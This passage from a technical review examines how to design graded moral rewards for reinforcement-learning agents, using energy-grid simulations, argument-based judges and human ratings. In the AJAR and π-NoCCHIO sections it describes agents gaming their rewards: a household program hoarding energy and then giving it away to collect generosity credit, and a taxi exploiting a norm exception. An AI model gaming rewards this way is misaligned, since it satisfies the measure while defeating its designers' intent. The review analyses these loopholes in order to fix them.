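Chaput and colleagues used these rewards to train their two algorithms, Q-SOM and Q-DSOM. Ordinary Q-learning needs a table with an entry for every pair of situation and action, which is impossible when both consist of continuous numbers. Q-SOM instead uses two self-organising maps, which are grids of typical examples, or prototypes, that gradually move towards the data. In the best configuration, one map holds 144 typical situations and the other holds nine typical actions, so each building's program needs a table of only 1,296 action values.

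Every hour, the program goes through four steps:

1. It finds the typical situation closest to its current observations.
2. It picks one of the nine typical actions at random, with better odds for those with higher action values in that situation.
3. It adds a little noise to that action's six numbers and carries out the result.
4. It uses the reward to update the table, including the entries for similar situations and actions. It also moves the typical situation towards what it observed and, if the noisy action was an improvement, the typical action towards that.

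Self-organising maps normally make smaller and smaller adjustments so that they stabilise. A program that had stabilised could not respond if society's moral priorities changed, so Chaput and colleagues keep the rate of adjustment constant. Q-DSOM uses a dynamic version of the maps, which barely changes when a situation is close to an existing prototype but changes a lot when the situation is unfamiliar.

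They compared both algorithms with two established ones. DDPG trains one neural network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. MADDPG extends it to groups by giving the second network every building's observations, actions and rewards during training, which gives up the privacy that the other three algorithms preserve. They ran each algorithm ten times with each reward in each of four scenarios, which had 26 or 100 buildings, with or without seasonal changes in energy needs.

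A run's score is the group's reward averaged over all steps. For equity, Chaput and colleagues describe this as the Hoover index itself, but they must mean one minus the index, since otherwise a score near 1 would indicate extreme inequality. These are the average scores for 26 buildings without seasons:

| Reward | Q-SOM | Q-DSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
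| Over-consumption | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Reward changes once | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Reward changes twice | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The top three are practically tied on equity. The reported p-value for Q-SOM against DDPG is 0.0000054, the smallest a rank test can produce with ten runs on each side, so every Q-SOM run beat every DDPG run. But the margin was about 0.01, which is too small to matter to the neighbourhood's residents.

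On over-consumption, the difference between Q-SOM and DDPG could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Q-SOM scored much higher than DDPG with 26 buildings and seasons (0.87 against 0.68), but the two again did not differ significantly in either scenario with 100 buildings. Q-DSOM scored below the simpler Q-SOM on every reward in every scenario. MADDPG came last throughout, despite having the most information during training.

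In the last two tests, the reward changed partway through the run, as if moral priorities had shifted. For the first 2,000 steps it covered only over-consumption, then it became the average of over-consumption and equity. The harder test added comfort to the average after 6,000 steps. Q-SOM's lead over DDPG is most consistent in these two tests. With 100 buildings, seasons and two reward changes, Q-SOM scored 0.83 and DDPG scored 0.71.

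That is decent evidence that Q-SOM handles a changing reward better than DDPG. It is weaker evidence of how well Q-SOM adapts, because the score also covers the steps before the change, and the later reward is easier. A program that scores 0.88 on over-consumption and 1.00 on equity would average 0.94 after the first change without having learned anything new. A more direct test would compare each program after the change with one trained on the new reward from the start.

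The experiment compares four learning algorithms that all learned from graded rewards, so it doesn't test whether a graded reward works better than a binary one.

### What the measures miss

Like the formula for the 10% rule, the over-consumption measure has a trivial solution, which is to consume nothing. Chaput and colleagues point out that comfort has the opposite one, since a building can guarantee itself a comfort close to 1 by consuming as much as possible. Equity has a similar weakness because the Hoover index depends only on proportions. Comforts of 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 get the same equity score as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and a neighbourhood where every household had a comfort of 0.1 would get a perfect 1.00. The equity scores in the table could therefore occur even if every household had low comfort.

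The over-consumption measure has another loophole because it counts only the energy that buildings take from the local grid. A household can buy all its energy from the national grid and still score perfectly, even though the simulator's environmental value is to avoid such purchases. This is presumably why the documentation describes the match as partial.

To avoid trivial solutions, Chaput and colleagues add or multiply opposed measures, so that a household can't score well by consuming nothing if comfort also counts. This works only if each measure reasonably represents the value behind it. In *Positioning, abstract overview and illustrative domain*, Chaput assumes that the energy a type of building consumed in the public data is what its inhabitants needed, so a family that left the heating off because it couldn't afford the bill would appear to need very little. The equity formula also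 gives each building one entry in the list of comforts, so a cold school full of children counts no more than a cold house.

Some values have no obvious measure. The simulator tracks each building's profits and costs from trading energy, but its documentation lists no reward function for affordability. The same bill can be trivial for one household and ruinous for another, so the designer would need to know each household's budget to score affordability. Privacy would be even harder to score hour by hour, but it needs no reward here because the limits on what each program can observe already protect it.

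Other moral considerations are much easier for a designer to write as rules than to express as numbers. For example, a household that went without heating yesterday so that its neighbours could stay warm has a claim to extra energy today.

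## Scoring actions with moral rules and arguments

A designer can write a one-line rule that gives a household a claim to extra energy after a cold day. But a rule either applies or it doesn't, and a learning program needs a score that rises as its actions improve. One solution is to apply many such rules to the same action and count the results.

Chaput's thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* presents two systems that score actions in the energy grid. LAJIMA (Logic-based Agents for JudgIng Morally-embedded Actions) uses logical rules and first appeared in *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (2021). AJAR uses arguments that can defeat one another and later had its own paper, *AJAR* (2023). In both systems, each moral value has its own judge, a small program that scores every building's action on that value alone.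 The system then combines the judges' scores into one reward.

### A verdict on each part of an action

A LAJIMA judge looks separately at each of the six numbers that make up a building's action and labels it moral, immoral or neutral. For example, the judge for environmental sustainability labels a purchase from the national grid moral if it is at most 100 watt-hours and immoral if it is larger. The judge's score is the share of favourable verdicts among those that aren't neutral:

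$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{moral}}{\text{moral} + \text{immoral}}$$

If every verdict is neutral, the score is 0.5. Chaput illustrates this with two judges and an action that has only three components:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | moral | neutral | neutral | 1 |
| Judge 2 | immoral | immoral | moral | 1/3 |

The reward is the average of the two scores, 2/3.

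With six components, a judge's score can take 13 different values, but only if the judge has rules for several components. A judge whose only rule was about purchases would always return 0 or 1, and would give a household no credit for cutting its purchases from 2,000 watt-hours to 200. The other judges would give credit for this cut only if one of their thresholds lay between those two amounts.

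The formula also doesn't measure how much good an action does. One moral verdict and five neutral ones give a score of 1, the same as six moral verdicts, while five moral verdicts and one immoral one give 0.83. And because a LAJIMA rule applies to only one component at a time, it can't compare two of them. A household that gives its neighbours 500 watt-hours while buying 500 from the national grid gets separate verdicts for the gift and the purchase, and no rule can account for the fact that it is just passing on national energy.

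### Arguments that defeat other arguments

In AJAR, the designer can write any number of arguments about the action as a whole. Each argument has a condition that determines when it applies. It may count for the action (a "pro"), count against it (a "con"), or be neutral and serve only to attack other arguments. Chaput gives an example with three arguments:

- **A:** the household did not consume too much.
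- **B:** the household consumed more than the average. This attacks A.
- **C:** the household had been short of energy for several hours. This attacks B.

The judge then works through these steps:

1. It removes every argument whose condition is false in the current hour, along with that argument's attacks.
2. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, and removes the arguments that those attack. It repeats this until nothing changes.
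3. It counts the accepted pros and cons and converts the counts into a score.

Suppose a household consumes more than the average after several hours of shortage. Nothing attacks C, so the judge accepts it and removes B. That leaves A without an attacker, so the judge accepts A too, and the household gets credit for reasonable consumption. If the household had plenty of energy beforehand, C doesn't apply, so B stands and defeats A.

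The set of accepted arguments is called the grounded extension. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. The grounded extension is the smallest set that has no internal attacks and contains exactly the arguments it defends. Every graph of arguments has exactly one grounded extension, so the judge never has to choose between rival sets. An algorithm can find it in time proportional to the total number of arguments and attacks.

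The grounded extension is a cautious choice. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, the judge accepts neither. A designer who models two conflicting claims to the same energy this way would find that both disappear from the count. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, warns that mutual attacks and cycles can lead to undesired behaviour, and recommends other ways of selecting arguments for such graphs. (Benoît Alcaraz worked on AJAR as Chaput's intern.)

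To grade a quantity, the designer can write a series of arguments against an action, each with a higher threshold. In Chaput's example, the three arguments are that the household consumed over 10%, 20% or 30% more than the average. At 27% above average, the first two apply. Cutting consumption to 21% above average doesn't change the score because both still apply, but at 19% only the first does. The series would also capture most of the improvement from 20% to 12% that a binary reward misses, provided the household starts just above 20%.

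The spacing of the rungs matters because the learner finds improvements by random exploration. Suppose a household is at 27% and its exploration noise has a standard deviation of two percentage points. Only about one try in 4,300 would take it below 20%. With a rung every two points, almost one try in three would take it below the next rung, at 26%. But that ladder needs 15 arguments to reach 30%, which makes the graph harder to read, and readability is one of the main reasons for using arguments.

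A ladder also gives its subject extra weight, because AJAR counts every argument equally. Suppose three of a judge's four possible cons are rungs for over-consumption, and the fourth is that a neighbour had no heating. A household that takes 30% too much incurs three cons, while one that leaves a neighbour without heating incurs one. The designer may only have wanted finer steps for consumption, but has made over-consumption count up to three times as much as the neighbour's heating.

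AJAR's judges need more data than LAJIMA's. A LAJIMA judge receives only the observations and action of the building's program, while an AJAR judge receives data from the whole neighbourhood so that it can compare a household with the average. Neighbours still can't see each other's data, but Chaput acknowledges that some residents may not want to share theirs even with a central judge.

### Converting the counts into a score

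Chaput tested five formulas, called judgment functions, for converting the counts into a score. Let $p$ and $c$ be the numbers of pros and cons the judge accepts, $P$ and $C$ the numbers in the complete graph, and $M$ the largest value of $p + c$ so far.

$$\text{simple} = \frac{p}{p+c} \qquad \text{diff} = \frac{p}{P} - \frac{c}{C} \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{p^2 - c^2}{M}$$

$$\text{grad} = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p}{P} - 0.5\,\frac{c}{C} \qquad \text{offset} = \min\left(1, \frac{1+p}{1+c}\right)$$

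If there are no accepted pros or cons, simple returns 0.5. For a graph with four possible pros and four possible cons, and with $M = 4$, the functions give these scores:

| Accepted pros, cons | simple | diff | ratio | grad | offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 0 | −0.75 | −2.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0, 2 | 0 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
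| 3, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows show a household that behaves badly but improves, because one of three objections to its action disappears. Simple stays at 0, so the household gets no signal that it has improved. Grad doubles from 0.125 to 0.25, and offset rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

Chaput compares the functions partly by how many different values they can return, but that can be misleading. For this graph, simple has 13 possible values and grad has nine. But 11 of simple's values only distinguish between mixtures of pros and cons. Simple gives 0 to any action with only cons and 1 to any action with only pros, however many there are. Grad's nine values are evenly spaced, so every argument gained or lost changes the score by 0.125.

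Offset is too flat at the top, whereas simple is too flat at the bottom. It reaches its maximum as soon as the pros equal the cons, so a household with two arguments in its favour and two against cannot score any higher. Even an action that no argument applies to gets a perfect score.

Grad is just diff on another scale, since $\text{grad} = (\text{diff} + 1)/2$. On a grid that runs indefinitely, the two functions therefore reward the same behaviour. (The scale can still affect training, for example how strongly Q-SOM favours actions with higher values.)

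Both depend on how many arguments the designer wrote. If some arguments can never be true at the same time, such as "bought nothing" and "bought a little", no action can reach the top score. Adding arguments also changes how much the existing ones count. With four possible cons, one con cancels one pro, but if the designer adds four more cons, it takes two to cancel a pro.

Ratio is meant to avoid unreachable scores by comparing the counts with the largest number of arguments the judge has actually accepted. But the formula can give scores far above 1 or below −1, as the table shows. *Source code for ajar.judgment* implements the same formula, so it isn't a misprint in the thesis. Dividing by $p + c$ as well would give $(p-c)/M$, which stays between −1 and 1 and may be what Chaput intended.

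Ratio can also score the same behaviour differently as training goes on. Two pros and no cons score 2 while the record is two arguments, but only 1 after the record rises to four, which halves the household's reward. The code makes this worse by keeping a single record for all the judges, so it may divide the scores of a judge with a small graph by a record from a much larger graph.

### A household that hoards energy and then gives it away

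Designers can also use AJAR's attacks to repair a reward that a program has learned to exploit. Chaput imagines a household that stores a lot of energy in one hour so that it can give some away in the next and score highly for generosity. Its rewards might alternate between 0.2 and 0.8. A designer who saw only these numbers would suspect a problem but not know what it was. The designer could find the cause in the list of accepted arguments, where "stored too much energy" appears in every low-scoring hour and "gave a lot of energy" in every high-scoring one. According to the software's documentation, *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, each judge records which arguments it accepted at the last step and how often it has accepted each one overall.

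The designer can fix this by adding an argument that applies when the household stored a lot in the previous hour and that attacks the argument praising the gift. Suppose this lowers the reward for the giving hour from 0.8 to 0.5. The average reward for hoarding and then giving falls from 0.5 to 0.35. If the household could get 0.4 every hour by behaving normally, it would no longer gain by hoarding. If normal behaviour brought only 0.3, hoarding would still bring a higher reward, and the designer would need a stronger remedy, such as an extra con.

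The example is fictional, and the repair has gaps. A household could get around the new argument by storing energy, waiting an hour and then giving it away, because the argument checks only the previous hour. The argument also penalises useful storage, such as saving spare solar power at noon for the neighbours to use in the evening. The designer could add another argument, "there was plenty of local energy", to attack the one about hoarding and restore the praise.

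A building's program observes how full its battery is but not when it stored the energy. The same gift can therefore earn 0.8 or 0.5 in situations that the program's observations don't distinguish. Adding the amount stored in the previous hour to those observations would fix this.

### What the experimental scores measure

Chaput trained Q-SOM and Q-DSOM with both kinds of judge and ran each scenario ten times. In some scenarios, judges joined or left every 2,000 steps, as if society had adopted or dropped a moral value.

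With a single LAJIMA judge, the programs scored nearly 1 on affordability and on security of supply, but about 0.5 on inclusiveness. Inclusiveness may be harder to learn, as Chaput suggests. But a LAJIMA judge also returns 0.5 when it has no opinion on any component, so the average doesn't show whether the programs learned half of the desired behaviour or whether the judge's rules rarely applied.

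With AJAR, the scores were above 0.9 for every judgment function in every scenario. Offset, grad and simple scored slightly higher than diff and ratio, but this doesn't show that they are better functions, because each function was used to score the programs trained with it. For example, programs that ended every hour with two pros and two cons would score 1 under offset, 0.5 under simple and 0 under diff.

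Diff is a rescaled version of grad, so behaviour that averages 0.96 under grad averages 0.92 under diff. Any behaviour short of perfect scores lower under diff than under grad. Ratio scores can go well above 1, so a score of 0.9 might be far from the best possible.

The same objection applies to Chaput's tentative conclusion that the experiments show a better gradient for AJAR than for LAJIMA. A fair comparison would train programs with each function and then assess all of them by the same measures, such as comfort, inequality and purchases from the national grid.

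Comparing the two learning algorithms is fairer, because the same judges scored both. Q-DSOM did better than Q-SOM with AJAR in most experiments, but it had done worse with the numerical formulas, so the best algorithm may depend on the kind of reward. Chaput didn't retune either algorithm for the new rewards, since the aim was only to show that programs can learn from judges like these.

### Weakening an argument instead of removing it

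In AJAR, a successful attack removes an argument completely. Chaput suggests that a judge could instead weaken it, so that a household could get partial credit for an action that was good but not good enough. Researchers call methods that give each argument a degree of strength gradual semantics. One standard formula starts from a weight $w$ that the designer gives the argument, and divides it by one plus the total strength of its attackers:

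$$\text{strength} = \frac{w}{1 + \text{total strength of attackers}}$$

Suppose the argument "the household did not consume too much" has a weight of 1, and "the household consumed more than the average" attacks it with a strength of 0.5. The first argument's strength falls to $1/1.5 = 0.67$. If the household was short of energy, that fact can serve as an argument of strength 1 against the second argument, reducing the second argument's strength to $0.5/2 = 0.25$. The first argument's strength then rises to $1/1.25 = 0.80$. The judge could add up the strengths of the pros and subtract those of the cons to get the score.

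This alone doesn't solve the problem with the ladder. If the objection has a fixed weight and applies to any household above 20%, a drop from 27% to 21% still doesn't change the score. The weight has to depend on the measurement. If it equals the household's excess, the attacked argument has a strength of $1/1.27 = 0.79$ at 27%, 0.83 at 21% and 0.84 at 19%. Every small improvement then raises the score, as it would with a numerical formula, and the designer can still attach exceptions.

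Under this formula, though, no attack removes an argument entirely. If no weight is above 1, one attacker can at most halve an argument's strength. The hoarding household would keep half of its credit for generosity, whereas AJAR's original method would remove all of it. A designer might therefore want gradual attacks for matters of degree and complete removal for exceptions. The designer also has to choose the weights, and a number like 0.5 is harder for a resident or a lawyer to question than a plain sentence.

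Chaput is now working on a gradual version of AJAR. The project runs from January 2026 to December 2027, according to *ECIÉA*, a page by SyCoSMA, the research team that leads it. In the January 2026 slides *Vers l’explication du comportement d’agents IA éthiquement alignés*, Chaput (2026) plans to improve AJAR with a gradual semantics in 2026 and find a systematic way to build the graph from a moral value. The plan for 2027 is to explain the rewards through a dialogue and test whether non-specialists understand the judgments. That test matters because AJAR's readability is still an assumption. In the thesis, Chaput recalls that doctors found the medical program Mycin hard to understand even though it could list the rules it had used. Chaput expects graphs to be easier to understand, but didn't test this in the thesis.

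The project's test case is a simulated garden in which gardeners earn money by picking flowers that also absorb pollution. A rose sells for five times as much as a daisy but absorbs nothing until it is fully grown, while a daisy absorbs a little from the start. Picking a flower of either kind relieves the gardener's poverty but stops the flower from absorbing pollution. At the time of the slides, the garden still used numerical formulas as placeholders for the argument-based rewards.

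The hardest part may be writing the graph. In *Using argumentation to design reward functions*, Chaput (2023) asks whether designers can express all moral values as arguments, and answers "probably not". *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* relies less on a designer for the arguments. Two programs debate a decision by taking turns presenting evidence, and the outcome determines how justifiable the decision was, which sets the reward.

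### Penalties for proven violations

Other researchers use logic to detect violations rather than to grade actions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. A program called the normative supervisor translates the current situation and a set of norms into logical formulas. A theorem prover then checks whether these formulas imply that the chosen action is forbidden. The learner receives a fixed penalty if they do and 0 otherwise.

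This reward is binary, but the designer doesn't have to list the forbidden actions. In Neufeld's version of Pac-Man, the only obligation is to be benevolent. Under other norms, eating a person is not benevolent and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person, so the prover can derive that Pac-Man must not eat blue ghosts.

Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which policies comply best. Changing it from −1 to −100 multiplies every policy's expected penalty by 100, so their order stays the same. The learner can use this by keeping separate action values for penalties and for game points. It first finds the actions with the lowest expected penalty, then picks the one among them that earns the most points. The result depends on all violations having the same penalty. If some violations are worse than others, the designer has to decide how much larger their penalties should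 be.

In tests over 1,000 games, the penalties greatly reduced the number of ghosts eaten but didn't eliminate the behaviour. Neufeld also tested the supervisor as a filter that blocks forbidden actions during play:

| Training | Filter during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game points only | no | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Points and penalties | no | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Game points only | yes | 46.6% | 0 |
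| Points and penalties | yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented violations but made the program play badly, because it had learned to rely on moves it could no longer make. When training included penalties, the program learned routes that avoided the forbidden moves. The one ghost eaten in the last row was an accident. Pac-Man ran into it just as he swallowed the pellet that turns ghosts blue.

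Neufeld recognises that a fixed penalty is too crude for some norms. Suppose a household ought to stay within its energy allowance, and ought to warn its neighbours if it doesn't. Exceeding the allowance with a warning is better than exceeding it without one, but the supervisor penalises both equally because both violate the duty to stay within the allowance. Neufeld suggests that it might be appropriate to grade penalties by how much of the norm system an action violates. An earlier version of the supervisor already scores actions this way when every available action breaks some norm, so that it can recommend the least bad one.

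Alcaraz combines this kind of learner with AJAR's arguments in a system called π-NoCCHIO. Alcaraz criticises AJAR mainly for combining the judges' scores in a largely arbitrary way and for letting a program trade moral scores against success at its task, which is unacceptable if norms are obligations. In π-NoCCHIO, arguments determine only whether a norm applies. For example, one norm forbids stopping on the road. A taxi company's argument makes an exception for taxis, but the police's arguments defeat that exception on a high-speed road or when a parking space is nearby. A taxi that stops on an ordinary street with no parking space nearby gets 0, and one that stops on a high-speed road gets −1.

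The judge adds up these results for all the norms, so the total still reflects how many norms the program broke. The designer can also give each norm its own penalty, in which case many minor violations can outweigh a serious one. The learner keeps its expected violations separate from its ordinary reward, as Neufeld's does, so no fare can justify stopping illegally. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts exceptions from data about past behaviour, so designers don't have to write every exception by hand.

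Exceptions give a program a new way to game the norms instead of following them, a behaviour Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. In the taxi example, the exception covers only taxis in service, so an off-duty taxi could put itself in service just to be allowed to stop.

### Feedback that names a duty instead of a grade

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) object to moral rewards in general, because using them assumes that the moral quality of an action can be expressed as a number. They also think that a program that picks the action with the highest expected reward can't properly justify what it did. In their design, a moral judge, either a person or another program, tells the learner which duty it violated and why. If the learner did nothing wrong, the judge gives no feedback.

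Their example is a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. The robot could push people standing on the bridge into the water, and people sometimes fall in by themselves and drown unless it pulls them out. Suppose the robot has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but not which duty comes first. When someone is on the bridge and someone else is drowning beyond it, the robot can't both wait and rescue, so it chooses at random. If it waits, the judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. From then on, the robot gives rescuing priority over waiting and blocks any action that conflicts with a rescue.

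A single correction applies to every later situation with the same morally relevant facts, whereas a learner that relies on rewards may need many attempts. The robot can also state the reason for its choice. But strict priorities ignore quantities, so the robot will push three people off the bridge to reach one drowning person, even if it has little chance of arriving in time. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) presents the first working version of such a robot and discusses as a weakness that it neglects consequences and their probabilities.

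This approach also uses rewards. An obligation to rescue someone doesn't specify how the robot should reach them, so Dargasz proposes using reinforcement learning to train a separate part of the program to carry out rescues. A graded reward could give that part more credit for a faster rescue.

To correct the robot, the judge must also know which duty it should have followed. This is a reasonable demand when someone is drowning, but it is much harder to meet when a household has to divide scarce energy between its own rooms and its neighbours'. A person who can't name the right duty in that case may still be able to say which of two ways of dividing the energy is better.

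## Scoring actions from human ratings and comparisons

A designer can get graded judgments by asking people to give each action a number or to say which of two actions is better. Numbers can serve directly as rewards, but people use the same scale differently. Comparisons are easier to make, but the designer needs a statistical model to turn them into scores, and those scores have no natural zero.

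### Asking for a number

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used human ratings as rewards in a small experiment in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023). They wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 (very immoral) to 100 (very virtuous), and each action's score was its average rating.

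A program then made 1,000 choices. Each time it picked one of ten actions, drawn at random from half the list, and received that action's score plus a little noise. It also had a table of how similar people found each pair of actions, so a low score for one kind of theft could steer it away from others. Its choices averaged 80 points, and about 38 of them scored below 50, the cutoff for a bad action. It then chose among the 25 actions it had never tried, without further learning, and averaged 71 points with 18 bad choices. When the similarity table reflected only the length of each description, the program averaged 44 points with 594 bad choices in the first test, and 52 points with 438 bad choices on the untried actions.

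The scores also captured an improvement that the count of bad actions missed. Programs with more human-like similarity tables sometimes made more bad choices during training. But they mostly chose actions just below the cutoff, and far fewer with scores near 0. (Wynn and colleagues also tried binary rewards in preliminary experiments, but don't report the results.)

The noise in the reward had a standard deviation of one point, and individual raters usually disagree by much more. The experiment therefore shows that a program can learn from a stable average, which is easier than learning from one person's feedback at a time.

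In the earlier *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used a coarser scale. They spent six months labelling the morally relevant events in 25 text adventure games, recording whether each event is good or bad, whom it affects, and its degree from 1 to 3. Murder has a degree of 3, theft 2 and attempted theft 1. The labellers compared each event with a set of examples, which helped them use the scale consistently.

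Hendrycks and colleagues meant the labels for testing programs, not for training them. Their main test adds up the degrees of all the immoral actions that affect others, so three attempted thefts count as much as a murder. This weighting affects which program scores better. A program that avoided actions a language model classed as immoral had a total of 1.90 per game. Another, which avoided actions a language model rated as unpleasant, had a higher total of 2.44 but a lower total for degree-3 actions alone, at 0.040 compared with 0.054. If degree-3 actions counted about 40 times as much, the second program would score better. A murder would then count as much as 120 attempted thefts, which does not seem excessive.

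Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a graded penalty, which did worse than a fixed one. Their better program subtracted 10 from an action's value if the language model's immorality score passed a threshold. When they multiplied the penalty by the score instead, the total rose from 1.90 to 2.42 and the program made less progress in the games. But the score is the model's confidence that an action is immoral, and is a poor measure of how immoral it is. A harmless action with a score of 0.2 lost 2 points. The result is a good reason not to use a noisy probability to measure severity, but the experiment didn't test penalties graded by severity.

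### From choices to scores

A rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident that it is better than another, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested this by having the same 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. The experts' rankings scored 0.795 for agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them from 1 to 5. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still did better when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each. The advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, so comparisons may also suit ethical judgements, although judging paintings is very different from judging moral choices.

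The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose each action has a hidden strength $h$, and the odds that a person prefers A to B are $h_A/h_B$. If A is three times as strong, people prefer it three times out of four. Now let the score be the logarithm of the strength, $s = \ln h$. Then

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{h_A}{h_A + h_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

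The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Solving for that difference gives

$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer A:

| Share preferring A | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 73% | 1.0 |
| 88% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 |

If everybody prefers A, the gap is infinite, so in practice a designer has to limit how large the scores can get.

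A designer can check the model's predictions against real choices. If 73% of raters prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each score gap is about 1.0, so the gap between A and C is about 2.0 and 88% should prefer A to C. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because a different quality matters most in each comparison. If each of those majorities is 73% and raters see every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores for all three actions are equal, even though raters clearly prefer one action in every pair.

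*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no scores fit the observed choices exactly, training finds the scores that come closest, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. A designer can therefore change the scores by changing which pairs people compare, even if nobody's opinion changes.

### Better, but not good enough

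The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so scores learned from choices have an arbitrary zero point. Three generous actions scored 2, 1 and 0 could produce the same votes as three cruel ones scored −1, −2 and −3, so we can't tell from comparisons where acceptable behaviour begins.

This matters even on a grid that runs indefinitely, because raters usually compare actions in the same situation, so the scores in each situation can include a different arbitrary constant. Suppose people compare what a household could do with a full battery, and separately what it could do with an empty one. Adding 5 to every score in the empty-battery situation fits their choices equally well, but a program that adds up rewards over time would then learn to drain its battery. The scores from a reward model, which is a program trained to predict scores from people's judgments, will include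 some constant for each situation, but the comparisons don't determine it.

A few ratings can fix this. Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on as anchors, and used comparisons to place the other paintings around them. They tried two statistical methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale with anchors and 0.282 without them. For the energy grid, people could rate a few actions in each situation as clearly acceptable, barely acceptable or unacceptable, and compare the rest with those.

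### What a split vote means

Suppose 60% of people think a household should give its stored energy to a cold neighbour, and 40% think it should keep the energy for its own children. The model gives a gap of 0.4 between the two options' scores, which looks like a small ethical difference. That is reasonable if everybody finds the options almost equal. But if 60% are certain that the neighbour comes first and 40% are just as certain that the children do, nobody thinks the difference is small.

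The designer can distinguish firm convictions from answers that vary by chance by asking the same people again. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the neighbour each time, they will repeat their answer only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). People with firm convictions will almost always repeat theirs.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes disagreement caused by mistakes or unclear instructions, which a designer should try to remove, from disagreement caused by personal beliefs, which is worth recording. Beliefs play a part in judgments of harm. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a set of 150 requests to a chatbot with 100 harm ratings each, the raters' traits explained systematic differences between their ratings.

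Raters also disagree when the choice isn't close. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the majority of experts and the majority of crowd workers preferred opposite chatbot answers in about one in eleven comparisons. This happened about as often when the chatbots were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched. Both groups still ranked the six chatbots in the same order, because the differences cancelled out over many answers. These differences don't cancel out in the same way for a learner, because it receives a reward for each action separately.

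Collecting more choices between two options may not reveal what different groups of raters want. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the mix of preferences among differing raters requires rankings of three or more options. A designer can still show the disagreement by predicting a probability for each possible grade, as the model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does. Such predictions could distinguish an action that half the raters grade 1 and half grade 9 from one that everybody grades 5.

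### "Slightly better", "much better" and "about the same"

Many recent datasets also record how much better one option is. To use these labels, a designer can imagine that each rater perceives the score gap with some random error and picks a label according to where the result falls. Suppose a perceived gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as "about the same", and one beyond 2 in either direction counts as "much better". If the true gap is 1.0 in favour of A, the model predicts these labels:

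| Label | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| A much better | 26.9% |
| A slightly better | 35.4% |
| About the same | 19.5% |
| B slightly better | 13.5% |
| B much better | 4.7% |

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models this way on comparisons of chatbot answers, learning the thresholds together with the scores. In older methods, the designer picks numbers by hand, such as an extra gap of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better".

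Afsharrad and colleagues' preferred version had the highest average in seven of twelve tests against these older methods and two variants of their own. In a separate test against plain Bradley-Terry, which ignores the degree of preference, it reduced the number of wrong rankings from 433 to 282. This is good evidence that the labels contain useful information. They also report that the average size of an error fell from 3.8 to 0.5, but this is weaker evidence because their method penalises large thresholds, which tends to shrink all the scores and the errors with them.

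Other results suggest that raters' statements of how strongly they prefer one response are weak evidence. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to give larger gaps to stronger preferences. Using the raters' labels of "slight" and "clear" raised accuracy on an outside benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using the level of agreement between four raters raised it by 3.0 points. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), stronger stated preferences predicted which side another rater would take only 3.65 points better than weaker ones did.

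Agreement is a risky substitute in ethics, though, because it would give a small gap to any question on which people are firmly divided, such as who should get Sen's flute.

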